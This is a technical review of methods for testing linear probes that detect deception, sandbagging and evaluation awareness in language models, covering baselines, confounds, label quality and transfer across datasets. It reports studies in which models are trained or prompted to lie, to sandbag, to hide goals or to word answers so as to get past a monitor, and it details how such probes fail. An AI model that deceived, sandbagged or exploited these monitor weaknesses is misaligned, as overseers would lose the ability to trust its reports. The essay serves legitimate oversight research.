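A probe that fails this test may still be reading real information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about the layers that failed in the part-of-speech experiment, where much of the information was already in the token embeddings and survived the random layers. A probe's gain over chance includes both what the model computes and what its input already contained. Comparing with random networks separates the two, so the paper treats the trained model's gain over them as the quantity of interest.

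An untrained network is too strict a baseline for a claim about decodability alone. Sentiment was decodable from every layer of BERT, and that is true even though it was also decodable from random networks. The comparison is appropriate when researchers attribute the result to something the model learned.

Even then, it matters which parts they randomise. Pythia's embeddings were learned in training, so an R² of 0.45 at the input reflects geographical knowledge that the model acquired. A null that keeps the trained embeddings includes this knowledge in the baseline, which is right for studying what the later layers add but not for studying whether the model represents geography at all.

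Similar scores can also come from different kinds of information. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained network that received ELMo's word embeddings. A linear probe was 96.6 per cent accurate on the trained layer and 96.3 per cent on the untrained network, but its selectivity fell from 31.4 to 20.6. On the untrained network, the probe relied more on recognising individual words. Hewitt and Liang also cite Zhang and Bowman's earlier finding that trained networks clearly outperformed untrained ones when the probes had less training data. Memorising words takes many examples, so a small training set makes the comparison more informative here.

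For deception, the bigger worry is that an untrained network is too easy to beat. If sales transcripts lead to deception more often than coding ones, a probe can predict deception from the topic alone. A trained model encodes the topic much more clearly than an untrained one, so its probe will score higher even if the model doesn't represent the upcoming deception.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several nulls that take less compute, including partly trained versions of the model, networks with a single randomised block, and random rotations of the activations. Rotation doesn't work as a null for a linear probe with the usual penalty on squared weights, because rotating the weights in the same way restores every score. The AUROC would still be 0.68.

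Probing the trained input embeddings also takes little compute, and it tests how well the choice of words alone predicts the labels. The researchers have to average the embeddings over the whole transcript, because all 300 transcripts probably end with the same marker that opens the model's turn. A probe on the last token's embedding would then do no better than chance, as in Goel and colleagues' arithmetic experiment.

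### Classifiers that see only the text

A text-only classifier predicts the label without the model's activations. It is usually logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which are word counts that give more weight to words found in few texts. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), which probes for the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, text-only classifiers scored between 0.84 and 0.97. The activation probes scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher on Gemma 3 12B and 0.03 to 0.08 higher on Llama 3.1 8B. The paper concludes that Llama's activations contain some information beyond the text. By Alain and Bengio's reasoning, it would be more accurate to say that the activations make some information easier to extract than word counts do.

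Text classifiers also do worse with small samples. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for toxic language scored 0.904 with about 5,000 training labels and 0.836 with 500. Such a classifier has to learn which words matter from the labels alone, while a probe can use what the language model learned in training. With 240 transcripts, a word-count classifier may therefore score well below what is possible from the text alone. A classifier trained on sentence embeddings from a separate pretrained network is a fairer comparison.

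The text classifier must also be given all the text the model was given. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports that its probe's advantage over a TF-IDF classifier grew from 0.442 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.522 in the largest, and infers that larger models encode deception in ways increasingly distinct from surface features of the text. But the probe scored at least 0.998 on every model, so the increase came from the text classifier, whose score fell from about 0.56 to 0.48. The paper notes that scores below 0.5 inflate the gap. System prompts had told the models to answer honestly or falsely, so a classifier given those prompts should have separated the classes easily. This one was presumably given only the responses, while the model had been given both.

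### A control that a probe passed

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding comparison to test whether models encode what a user's query requires before writing a reply. Each query had three labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, such as by making a booking. They trained linear probes and text classifiers on the same 1,600 queries. The probes used the last prompt token in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers chose the layers on separate validation data.

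On 920 ordinary test queries, the probes got all three labels right 92.5 to 94.8 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 to 86.0 per cent for the text classifiers. Choo and colleagues then tested both on 220 queries with misleading wording. One stated that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asked how many it lists. The answer is in the query, although the title suggests a need to look up live inventory.

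| Method | All three labels right, 220 misleading queries |
|---|---|
| Probes, four models | 58.2% to 62.3% |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 38.6% |
| Sentence embeddings (E5) | 37.3% |
| Word and character sequences | 35.9% |

Misleading words also cut the probes' accuracy by about a third, but the probes still beat the best text classifier by 20 to 24 percentage points. Sampling error can't easily explain a gap that size. With 220 queries, the gap's standard error is about 5 points if the two methods make independent errors, and less if they tend to fail on the same queries.

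This comparison has two limitations. Language models wrote and screened the misleading queries, which Choo and colleagues describe as a targeted stress test. E5 is also worse at interpreting text than an 8-billion-parameter language model, which may explain part of the gap. The similar scores of the four probes support this explanation, since they suggest that any competent model extracts this information from a query.

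That doesn't undermine a claim about what queries require, but it would undermine a claim about deception, which concerns a particular model's next reply. The researchers in the running example should therefore also train a probe on a different model's activations for the same 300 transcripts. If this second probe predicts the first model's deception as well as the original probe does, the signal is probably in the transcripts, and the original probe provides no evidence of anything specific to the first model.

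### Reporting the gain

*Why2Speak* (2026), a study of when an AI system should intervene and when it should stay silent, reports a text-only baseline and a shuffled-label control for every probe, and chooses layers using only the training data. For the running example, such a report might contain these scores, all invented except the last:

| Classifier | AUROC on the 60 test transcripts |
|---|---|
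| Probe trained on shuffled labels, average | 0.50 |
| Probe on untrained networks, average | 0.56 |
| Averaged input embeddings | 0.57 |
| Word counts | 0.59 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.61 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.68 |

The probe's AUROC is 0.18 above chance but only 0.07 above the best baseline, and the researchers should report the smaller figure. They should choose the best baseline by cross-validation on the training data, because choosing it by test score would understate the gain.

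The gain over the baseline needs its own interval, because the baseline is also an estimate. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) probed models for signs that they had seen a benchmark's questions during training, and corrected the results for surface differences between those questions and a comparison set. One result had a p-value of 0.0075 when he treated the correction as exact, but 0.0745 when he included the variation in the correction.

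On 60 transcripts, the standard errors are 0.069 for the probe and 0.073 for the sentence-embedding classifier. If their AUROCs have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of their difference is 0.071 by the paired formula. The researchers would report a gain of 0.07, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.21. Using all 300 transcripts through nested cross-validation would at best narrow the interval to between 0.01 and 0.13. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gain of 0.07, they would need about 240 test transcripts of each class, six times as many as they would need to distinguish an AUROC of 0.68 from chance.

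## What the labels mark besides the intention

A probe can beat every text-only baseline without detecting deception. Suppose some of the prompts put pressure on the model to keep a secret, in different words each time. The model may recognise the pressure whatever the wording, while a word-count classifier misses it. If the pressure occurs in a share p of the deceptive transcripts and a share q of the honest ones, a probe that detects nothing else has an AUROC of

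0.5 + (p − q)/2

With p at 60 per cent and q at 24 per cent, this gives 0.68, the score in the running example.

### Instructions to deceive

Models rarely deceive without encouragement, so researchers often tell them to. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a common way to build a dataset for training deception probes. Researchers insert the same factual statement as the model's response twice, once after a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that asks for honesty and once after one that asks for dishonesty. The probe learns to predict which prompt the model received. It gets no activations from the last five tokens of the response, so its input might end at "The blue whale is the", before the word "largest" or "smallest". According to the paper, this forces the probe to learn the model's intent. But because the label is the instruction,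 a probe that has only learned to recognise the instruction would score just as well.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, works out how closely "told to deceive" matches "lied". If a model lies at rate d₁ when told to be honest and d₂ when told to deceive, the two labels agree on this share of a balanced dataset:

½ × [(1 − d₁) + d₂]

If the model lies 2 per cent of the time when told to be honest and 90 per cent of the time when told to lie, the instruction and the lie label agree on 94 per cent of examples, so a probe that detects only the instruction would look like a good lie detector. Jayabahu also inserted responses that made no true or false claim about the question. Probes could still tell the two instructions apart, although there was no lie to detect.

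Scores can be much lower when the model isn't instructed to deceive. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) instructed Llama-3.1-70B to be honest or deceptive in some scenarios and gave it only an incentive to deceive in others. In the incentive scenarios, another language model judged whether each response was deceptive. Probes on the response tokens had an AUROC of 1.000 for instructed deception and 0.981 for spontaneous deception. At the last token of the prompt, the position used in the running example, the score for spontaneous deception was only 0.604. Similarly, the detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separated instructed lies from truthful responses almost perfectly, but barely distinguished spontaneous lies from truthful responses.

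von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier linear probes on models playing characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther. Each model answered the same questions as a helpful assistant and in character. The system prompt alone therefore gave away which answers were false. To remove this clue, the researchers placed both answers after the character's prompt and scored the probes again.

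They also built a test in which the true answer disobeys an instruction. It asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)" as more truthful than "[11]". These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe's training data | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Truth opposed to obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
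| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Same, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes fell below chance once the system prompt no longer revealed the label. The next two stayed above chance, but ranked falsehoods that obeyed the prompt above truths that disobeyed it. Only the last probe, which von Klinski and colleagues built themselves, had training examples where telling the truth meant disobeying the prompt. That makes its perfect score in the last column unsurprising, and the 0.976 is better evidence. But other confounds may remain after the known ones are removed. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe had near-perfect scores when truth was opposed to obedience, to likelihood and to the character's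 beliefs, yet scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

### Reasoning that states the plan

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning contains a plan to underperform, a probe on those tokens can succeed by recognising the words. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, measures this effect for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. It compares probe scores before and after filtering out tokens that reveal the behaviour, such as system prompts and written reasoning. Filtering lowered the AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the set-up.

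The researchers also trained "model organisms", models deliberately given a behaviour for study, to show the behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, the probes scored 0.58 for bias, down from 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation, and 0.51 for sandbagging, down from 0.89. For sandbagging, the separation fell from about 1.7 standard deviations to almost none. The change in the text may not explain the whole fall, because the model changed too. A model trained to give wrong answers may give them automatically, without a plan that a probe could detect.

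Researchers can filter out the revealing tokens by ignoring their activations, or by deleting the tokens and running the model again. Ignoring the activations isn't enough if attention has already copied the information to later tokens. In the running example it would change nothing, because the probe reads only the last token. The researchers would have to delete the revealing sentence, run the model again and check whether it still deceives.

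A probe can nonetheless succeed when the text gives no clue. *Telling FIBS* reports a test with two model organisms that both deny having the same hidden goal. One has the goal and is lying, while the other is telling the truth. With the written reasoning removed, the probe told their denials apart with an AUROC of 0.995, which no classifier given only the text of the denials could do.

The result is open to another explanation, because the activations come from two differently trained models and any constant difference between them would help the probe. The probe was a small transformer that read six layers and many tokens, and its training data came from a collection of 163,016 transcripts, so the result required much more than a linear probe and a few hundred examples.

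### Format and length

Researchers who probe for evaluation awareness usually compare benchmark questions with real conversations, which also differ in layout and length. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separates purpose from layout with a 2×2 design, in which test questions and ordinary user requests each appear both in benchmark format and as casual text. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, put user requests into benchmark format by rewriting them as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

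The benchmark prompts had a median length of 248 characters and the user requests 113, so Devbunova first selected 1,076 requests whose lengths matched those of the benchmark prompts. The probes used last-token activations from Llama-3.1-8B. A standard probe trained on the usual contrast, benchmark questions against casual requests. A second probe trained on all four cells. This is how often each classified a prompt as an evaluation, at layer 24:

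| Prompts | Standard probe | Four-cell probe |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests as casual text | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| User requests as casual text | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The standard probe was detecting the benchmark layout rather than the formal style. When the requests were rewritten in a formal academic tone without that layout, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluations. Devbunova also found that DeepSeek had filled in answers in some of the rewritten requests. Removing these answers raised the standard probe's false-alarm rate on multiple-choice rewrites from 55–70 per cent to 94–95 per cent.

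Devbunova concludes that the four-cell probe learned the underlying concept, but the evidence for this is weaker. All the casual tests were opening lines from a single dialogue dataset, MuTual, so the probe could have learned to recognise that dataset. The probe also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use, although those prompts are meant to test models. A crossed design needs several sources in each cell, because otherwise the source becomes a new confound.

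### When two labels always agree

When two properties coincide on every training example, more data of the same kind can't show which one the probe has learned. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing" and studied it with a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter from a code that changes on every trial, so the letter alone doesn't show which bit the model reported.

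| User | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

On ally trials the last two columns are identical. A researcher who trains a "truth probe" on them gets exactly the same weights as one who trains a "prescribed-answer probe". On rival trials the columns are opposites. Take any two rival trials, one with a true bit of 1 and the other with 0. If the probe gives the first a higher score, it has ranked the pair correctly for truth and incorrectly for the prescribed answer. The same holds in reverse for every other pair, so on rival trials

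AUROC for truth + AUROC for prescribed answer = 1

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time. At the final layer, a truth probe trained on ally trials then had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. The same probe scored 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The truth was still decodable from the same activations, since a probe trained on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 for it. The first probe's low score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

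Mixing ally and rival trials works because the true bit equals the prescribed answer for an ally and its opposite for a rival. No weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role can reproduce that pattern, so the probe has to use something else. However, the mixed probe had about twice as many training examples, some of them labelled rival trials, which researchers may not have for a real model. It may also have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. In a harder version, where the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, the mixed probe's score stayed at chance through layer 16 of an instructed Gemma model and then rose to 1.000, which makes copying less likely.

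The identity doesn't determine which property a probe will track. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded system prompts and trained a new truth probe on the ally trials for each. The AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained under a fifteenth prompt and not retrained, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986 on the same rival trials. Held-out data from the training distribution couldn't have revealed this difference, because both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly.

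### Why deception is hard to label

Even with these confounds removed, a transcript labelled "deceptive" may not show an intention to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. To infer that intention from a false statement, researchers also need to know what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve.

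Some false statements may be reflexes. An opossum that plays dead fools predators without any view of what they believe, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be similar. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise and judge loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring some nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. That could be a plan to get past a monitor or just a learned habit of wording. Telling these apart would take experiments that vary the situation and observe how the model responds.

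The labels may also mark role-play. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark for honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing its own rigid posture and steady voice between lines of dialogue. The answer is dishonest by the benchmark's rules, but an actor who says the same lines isn't deceiving the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it very often named an AI safety researcher, but it seldom did so for prompts from real applications.

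In another case, the model may have been following an instruction. An early version of the Harm Pressure dataset asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, adds that the right answer will help the user build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter in reply. A wrong letter counts as deception. Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it was trying to disrupt the plan. This doesn't seem like an attempt to create a false belief, although Gemma may have been trying to deceive the user and failed to suppress the disclaimer.

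A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. When Gemini was playing one of the MASK characters, asking it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself correctly. The same request worked after the wording "Pretend you are Qwen" but not after "You are Qwen". The researchers conclude that "You are Qwen" probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its claim to be Qwen was a mistake and not a lie.

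Labels can miss deception too. In one MASK scenario, a church's staff know about a rodent infestation. The model admitted they knew but invented a pest-control company and claimed the rodents stayed well away from the sanctuary. MASK marked the answer as honest because it checks only whether the model lied about the staff's knowledge.

### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and find each useful but insufficient. One is to detect known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, as *Telling FIBS* does. It counts a model as believing something if the transcript contains clear evidence for it, if the model says it once the pressure to lie is gone, or if training required the model to learn it. Tyagi and Heimersheim likewise kept only examples where the model knew the right answer. Such checks exclude false statements made out of ignorance, but they don't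 resolve the Qwen case. Gemini calls itself Gemini when asked without the prompt, so a check based on a neutral question would count "I am Qwen" as a lie.

Researchers could instead take their labels from the model's written reasoning. A stated plan to deceive is usually clear evidence of intent, but this method labels a response honest if the model planned to deceive and didn't write the plan down. A probe trained on such labels may learn to detect only whether a plan is written down, which is another case of the leakage problem.

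Researchers who fine-tune a model to hold a secret belief and lie about it have to show that the model holds the belief before they can treat the labels as known. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were trained to hold. For example, a model that was supposed to believe its user was female assumed the user was male 23 per cent of the time.

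Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models and kept only responses where the written reasoning showed the belief. For the models with a belief about the user's gender, they also checked whether it affected other tasks, such as translating into French, whose grammar can depend on the speaker's gender. The belief showed up in 60 per cent of cases for one base model and 78 per cent for another. On lies by the trained models, a standard probe had an AUROC of 0.75, down from 0.91 on prompted lies, though *Telling FIBS* reports that its larger probes are highly effective in the same setting. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their method is circular, because verifying a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection. Their dataset can therefore contain only lies that some method can detect.

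The remaining workarounds are to study deception in realistic tasks and to hope that detectors trained on simple cases generalise. An agent's actions may reveal its beliefs better than conversation does, but realistic tasks also allow more explanations for what it did. The detectors may well generalise, but testing this requires the examples that researchers lack. Smith and colleagues also suggest giving a lie detector to one player in a bluffing game and checking whether that player wins more often. This avoids labelling individual statements, but in a game like Werewolf, where certain roles have to lie, the detector might only be detecting the role.

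### Borrowed and self-generated responses

Labels also depend on who wrote the response. Many datasets use responses written by another model or by the researchers, presented as if the probed model had written them. This takes little effort and lets several models share one dataset. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) trained probes on maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B because answers from each tested model would probably have varied more. But Llama was weaker than the tested models, so even its honest attempts could look like underperformance.

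A label on a borrowed response describes the text. The model reading the response didn't decide to write it, so the probe can at best learn how that model represents someone else's falsehood. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that probes trained on one model's text could detect invented details in other models' text, and concluded that the probes mostly capture features of factuality that aren't specific to one model. This is useful for fact-checking, but it means such a probe gives little information about the writer's state of mind.

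Mixing borrowed and self-generated responses can create another confound. If the lies are borrowed and the honest answers are the model's own, a probe can detect which text the model would have been unlikely to write. *Telling FIBS* therefore added borrowed responses to its sets of self-generated ones. In the running example, the label is what the model does next, so the researchers can't take labels from another model's replies.

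### A better dataset for the running example

Suppose the researchers suspect that their probe detects pressure to deceive. They can collect the same number of transcripts as before, but cross the pressure with the outcome:

| | Deceives | Doesn't deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure in the prompt | 75 | 75 |
| No pressure in the prompt | 75 | 75 |

A probe that detects only the pressure now scores 0.5, because the pressure is equally common in both classes. Deception without pressure will be rare, and the researchers may have to run thousands of prompts to find 75 cases. If they can't find enough, they can use the top row alone, which holds the pressure constant but halves the sample. *Telling FIBS* uses a similar crossed design. It follows true and false answers with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and supplies both possible replies. "Yes" is honest after one answer and a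 lie after the other, so a probe can't predict the label from the word alone.

Within each row, the researchers can pair transcripts that share a topic, format and length but lead to different outcomes. The prompts in a pair must differ by a small edit, because identical prompts would produce the same activation at the last prompt token. The researchers should vary the kind of edit so that no single kind is associated with deception. Any explicit instruction or stated plan should appear in both prompts or in neither.

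Matching also makes a weak signal easier to detect. If the probe's scores within a pair have a correlation of r, the deceptive transcript gets the higher score with probability

Φ(d/√(2(1 − r)))

For two unrelated transcripts, r is 0 and this is the ordinary AUROC. With the running example's separation of 0.66, the figure rises from 0.68 to 0.75 when r is 0.5, and to 0.85 when r is 0.8. It rises because variation that both transcripts share cancels out, not because the probe is better. The researchers should report this figure separately, since it isn't comparable with an AUROC over all pairs.

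Finally, people should label a random sample of responses themselves, without seeing the automatic labels. Luikham labelled 120 responses by hand and agreed with the language-model judge on 85 per cent for fabrication and 82 per cent for omission. If the judge's errors were random at the 15 per cent rate, the formula for label noise would raise the AUROC only from 0.604 to about 0.65. The errors weren't entirely random, though, because the judge sometimes marked a response as an omission for leaving out details that the user hadn't needed. This could teach a probe to detect short answers. An audit should therefore record both how many errors there are and what kind of transcripts they occur in. *Telling FIBS* estimates an error rate of 0.74 per cent, but its reference was another language model, which may make some of the same mistakes.

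This work helps more than a larger sample would. With 30,000 transcripts and the original imbalance in pressure, a probe that detects only pressure would still score 0.68, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.69. With 300 crossed transcripts and nested cross-validation, the interval around a score of 0.68 is at best 0.62 to 0.74, but pressure can no longer explain the score. A large training set was not enough either in tests by von Klinski and colleagues. When truth was opposed to obedience, a probe trained on 129,776 responses scored 0.032, and one trained on two texts scored 0.046.

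## Whether the probe works on other datasets

A crossed dataset removes only the confounds its builders thought of. To find others, researchers can test whether the probe transfers to a dataset built differently. In the running example, the 60 test transcripts come from the same source as the 240 training transcripts, so any cue that predicts the label in one set also predicts it in the other. The same cue may be absent from a dataset with different scenarios and a different way of getting the model to deceive, or it may be more common among that dataset's honest transcripts.

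The best-known deception probes did well on datasets they weren't trained on. In 2025, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B using simple data, such as statements made under honest and dishonest instructions. It then tested them on more realistic deception, including role-play, concealed insider trading and sandbagging. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the test settings, but Apollo's researchers still judged this performance insufficient for a robust defence against deception. Most later studies have found that probes transfer much less well, including on the same model.

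### Reading a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix has a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports one for each of its four Gemma 3 models. It uses factual questions answered under honest or deceptive instructions, role-played conversations, and answers that contradict the model's own estimated belief. This is the matrix for the largest model, with 27 billion parameters:

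| Trained on | Instructed answers | Role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The held-out scores on the diagonal are all 1.00, while the six transfer scores average only 0.42. Each transfer score can be compared with the diagonal score in the same column. For example, the probe trained on contradicted beliefs separates them perfectly, so a lack of information in the activations can't explain why the other two probes score 0.15 and 0.22 on that dataset.

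If the scores are roughly normal with equal spreads, the separation on the new dataset is

transferred separation = c × best possible separation on the new dataset

where c measures how well the probe's weights, w, line up with the best weights for the new dataset, v:

c = wᵀΣv / (√(wᵀΣw) × √(vᵀΣv))

Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the entries of the activation vary together within each class of the new dataset. The best weights, v, satisfy the condition that Σv equals the difference between the class means. So wᵀΣv is the difference between the classes' mean scores, √(wᵀΣw) is the standard deviation of the scores within each class, and √(vᵀΣv) is the best possible separation. Like an ordinary cosine, c ranges from −1 to 1.

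Suppose the best separation on the new dataset is 3, an AUROC of 0.98. A probe with c = 0.3 will score 0.74, one with c = 0 will score 0.5, and one with c = −0.5 will score 0.14. A reliable score of 0.14 therefore indicates as strong a signal as a score of 0.86, but with the wrong sign. Reversing the sign fixes the ranking. With a score this low, five labelled examples of each class would be enough to tell that the sign needs reversing about 99 times in 100, but an operator looking for a new kind of deception doesn't have those examples.

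Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared a closely related version of c with measured transfer between datasets on Llama-3.3-70B. Their measure accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in AUROC, while the ordinary cosine, which ignores Σ, accounted for 56 per cent. Some of that agreement is built in, because the measure is close to the transferred separation itself when the target dataset's own probe is nearly perfect (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026, *The Geometry of Lies*).

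Inverted scores also occur on Liars' Bench, a benchmark of lies told by open models. In one of its datasets, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has been shown to know. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model using more ordinary lies. Their logistic regression probes scored 0.13 and 0.14 on these denials at two depths. Probes trained on part of the denial dataset scored 0.94 and 0.95, but they read the activations at a follow-up question instead of the response. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents direct fabrications and false denials of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways.

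The wording of the answers may be a simpler explanation. On Llama-3.3-70B, Al Zami and colleagues found that about 90 per cent of the lies in this dataset were denials of knowledge, compared with 7 per cent of the honest answers. A classifier that flags denials as lies would score 0.916 by the formula for a single cue, without reading any activations. One that treats denials as honest would score 0.084, close to the 0.12 that the benchmark's own probe gets on that model.

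A probe's threshold may not transfer to a new dataset even when its ranking does, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe that ranked the false denials with an AUROC of 0.936, but at a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of answers to ordinary instructions, it flagged none of the 139 false denials.

### A replication on smaller models

In a forum post published in August 2026, a researcher applied Apollo's approach to five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The researcher trained a probe on each of three Apollo test datasets (171 insider-trading dialogues, 287 role-play dialogues and 932 sandbagging dialogues) and tested it on the other two. Each probe used activations averaged over the response, taken from a layer 27.5 per cent of the way through the model.

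Mean AUROCs were between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the same dataset, but the mean over the 30 transfers to other datasets was 0.468. All five role-play probes ranked the sandbagging dialogues backwards, with AUROCs from 0.157 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.273 for Gemma-2-9B. The standard errors were at most 0.016, so chance doesn't explain the inversion. The other 25 transfers averaged 0.52, which looks more like a general failure to transfer.

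This was not an exact replication, because Apollo's headline probes were trained on simpler data, while these were trained on one realistic dataset at a time. The small models were also given dialogues written by the 70B model. Al Zami and colleagues cite a finding by Kirch and co-workers that probes generalise worse when their training text comes from another source. Kirch and co-workers tested probes for eight behaviours, and deception probes lost the most AUROC when the subject matter changed.

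Probes trained on the sandbagging dataset scored 0.99 or higher on it even in the 1-billion-parameter model, which suggests the dataset contains an easy cue. In a September follow-up, the same researcher found one in the source of the questions. A score based only on which collection each question came from had an AUROC of 0.946. Most of the deceptive answers were to questions from a test of hazardous knowledge, and most of the honest ones were to general-knowledge questions. The follow-up didn't establish whether the probes used this cue.

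It mainly tested whether the inversion depended on which tokens the probe averaged. The role-play responses are free conversation, while the sandbagging responses are structured multiple-choice answers. The researcher replaced each sandbagging response with a single sentence stating the chosen answer, and compared averaging over the whole response with averaging over its last four tokens. These are the role-play probes' scores on 912 sandbagging examples, using Llama-3.2-3B:

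| Tokens averaged | Original response | One-sentence version |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 |

Rewriting the responses as single sentences raised one score by 0.207 and lowered the other by 0.192. The difference between these changes was 0.400, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.350 to 0.448. On the original responses, the inversion disappeared when the probe read only the last four tokens, so the inversion doesn't reflect a fixed opposition between role-play and sandbagging inside the model. But the experiment doesn't isolate format as the cause, because the rewriting also removed the reasoning that had justified the labels.

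### Changes of style

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* kept the kind of deception constant and varied the style of the answers. Its probes were trained on plain answers to factual questions. The models then answered questions honestly or falsely in eight styles, such as those of a pirate, a robot or a small child.

| Gemma 3 model | Instructed answers, same dataset | Average of six transfers | Average over eight styles |
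|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.999 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 4B | 0.998 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| 12B | 0.999 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 27B | 1.000 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

The same-dataset scores don't show these differences. At 27 billion parameters, an instruction to talk like a pirate reduced a nearly perfect probe's AUROC to 0.54. The paper suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully and so overwrite the surface differences that the probe had learned. It also reports that kinds of deception become more distinct as models grow, but the average transfer scores rise slightly up to 12 billion parameters and only then fall.

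Training on more varied text helped. The researcher added training examples in four of the styles and tested the new probes on the other four. The average AUROC was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. But the researcher also moved the 27B probe from layer 27 to layer 34. At layer 34, a probe trained only on plain answers already averaged 0.921 on the four unseen styles. At layer 27, such a probe had averaged 0.485. Most of the 27B improvement therefore came with the change of layer, and the added styles contributed about 0.06.

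The more robust probes may still be detecting the instruction to lie. In 29 to 41 per cent of the "deceptive" examples, the model was told to answer falsely but its response still contained the correct answer. On the 4B model, the original probe scored 0.999 on these failed lies and 0.998 on the successful ones.

The paper set its predictions before data collection. If deception had a single direction, a probe trained on any one dataset should score at least 0.90 on the others. No model met this criterion, so the paper rejected the hypothesis. It found weak support for a subspace of several dimensions, and the results were inconclusive on whether the representation was cone-shaped. The paper also rejected the idea that probes detect the model's uncertainty about the next token, because removing everything correlated with that uncertainty lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

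One of the paper's arguments against a single direction doesn't work. A probe restricted to the top principal component scored only 0.61 to 0.80, but PCA ignores the labels, so that component may not be the best direction for detecting deception. The full linear probe also reads a single direction, and its scores were nearly perfect. The paper's case against a single direction therefore depends on the transfer results.

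### One pair of datasets, many scores

The choice of layer can affect a probe's score as much as the choice of dataset. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Apollo's role-play data and tested it on the sandbagging data. Their probe scored 0.606, while the forum replication's scored 0.157 with the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the same datasets. Yoo and Skapars read a layer near the middle of the model instead of one about a quarter of the way through, and they also filtered the labels and scaled the activations differently.

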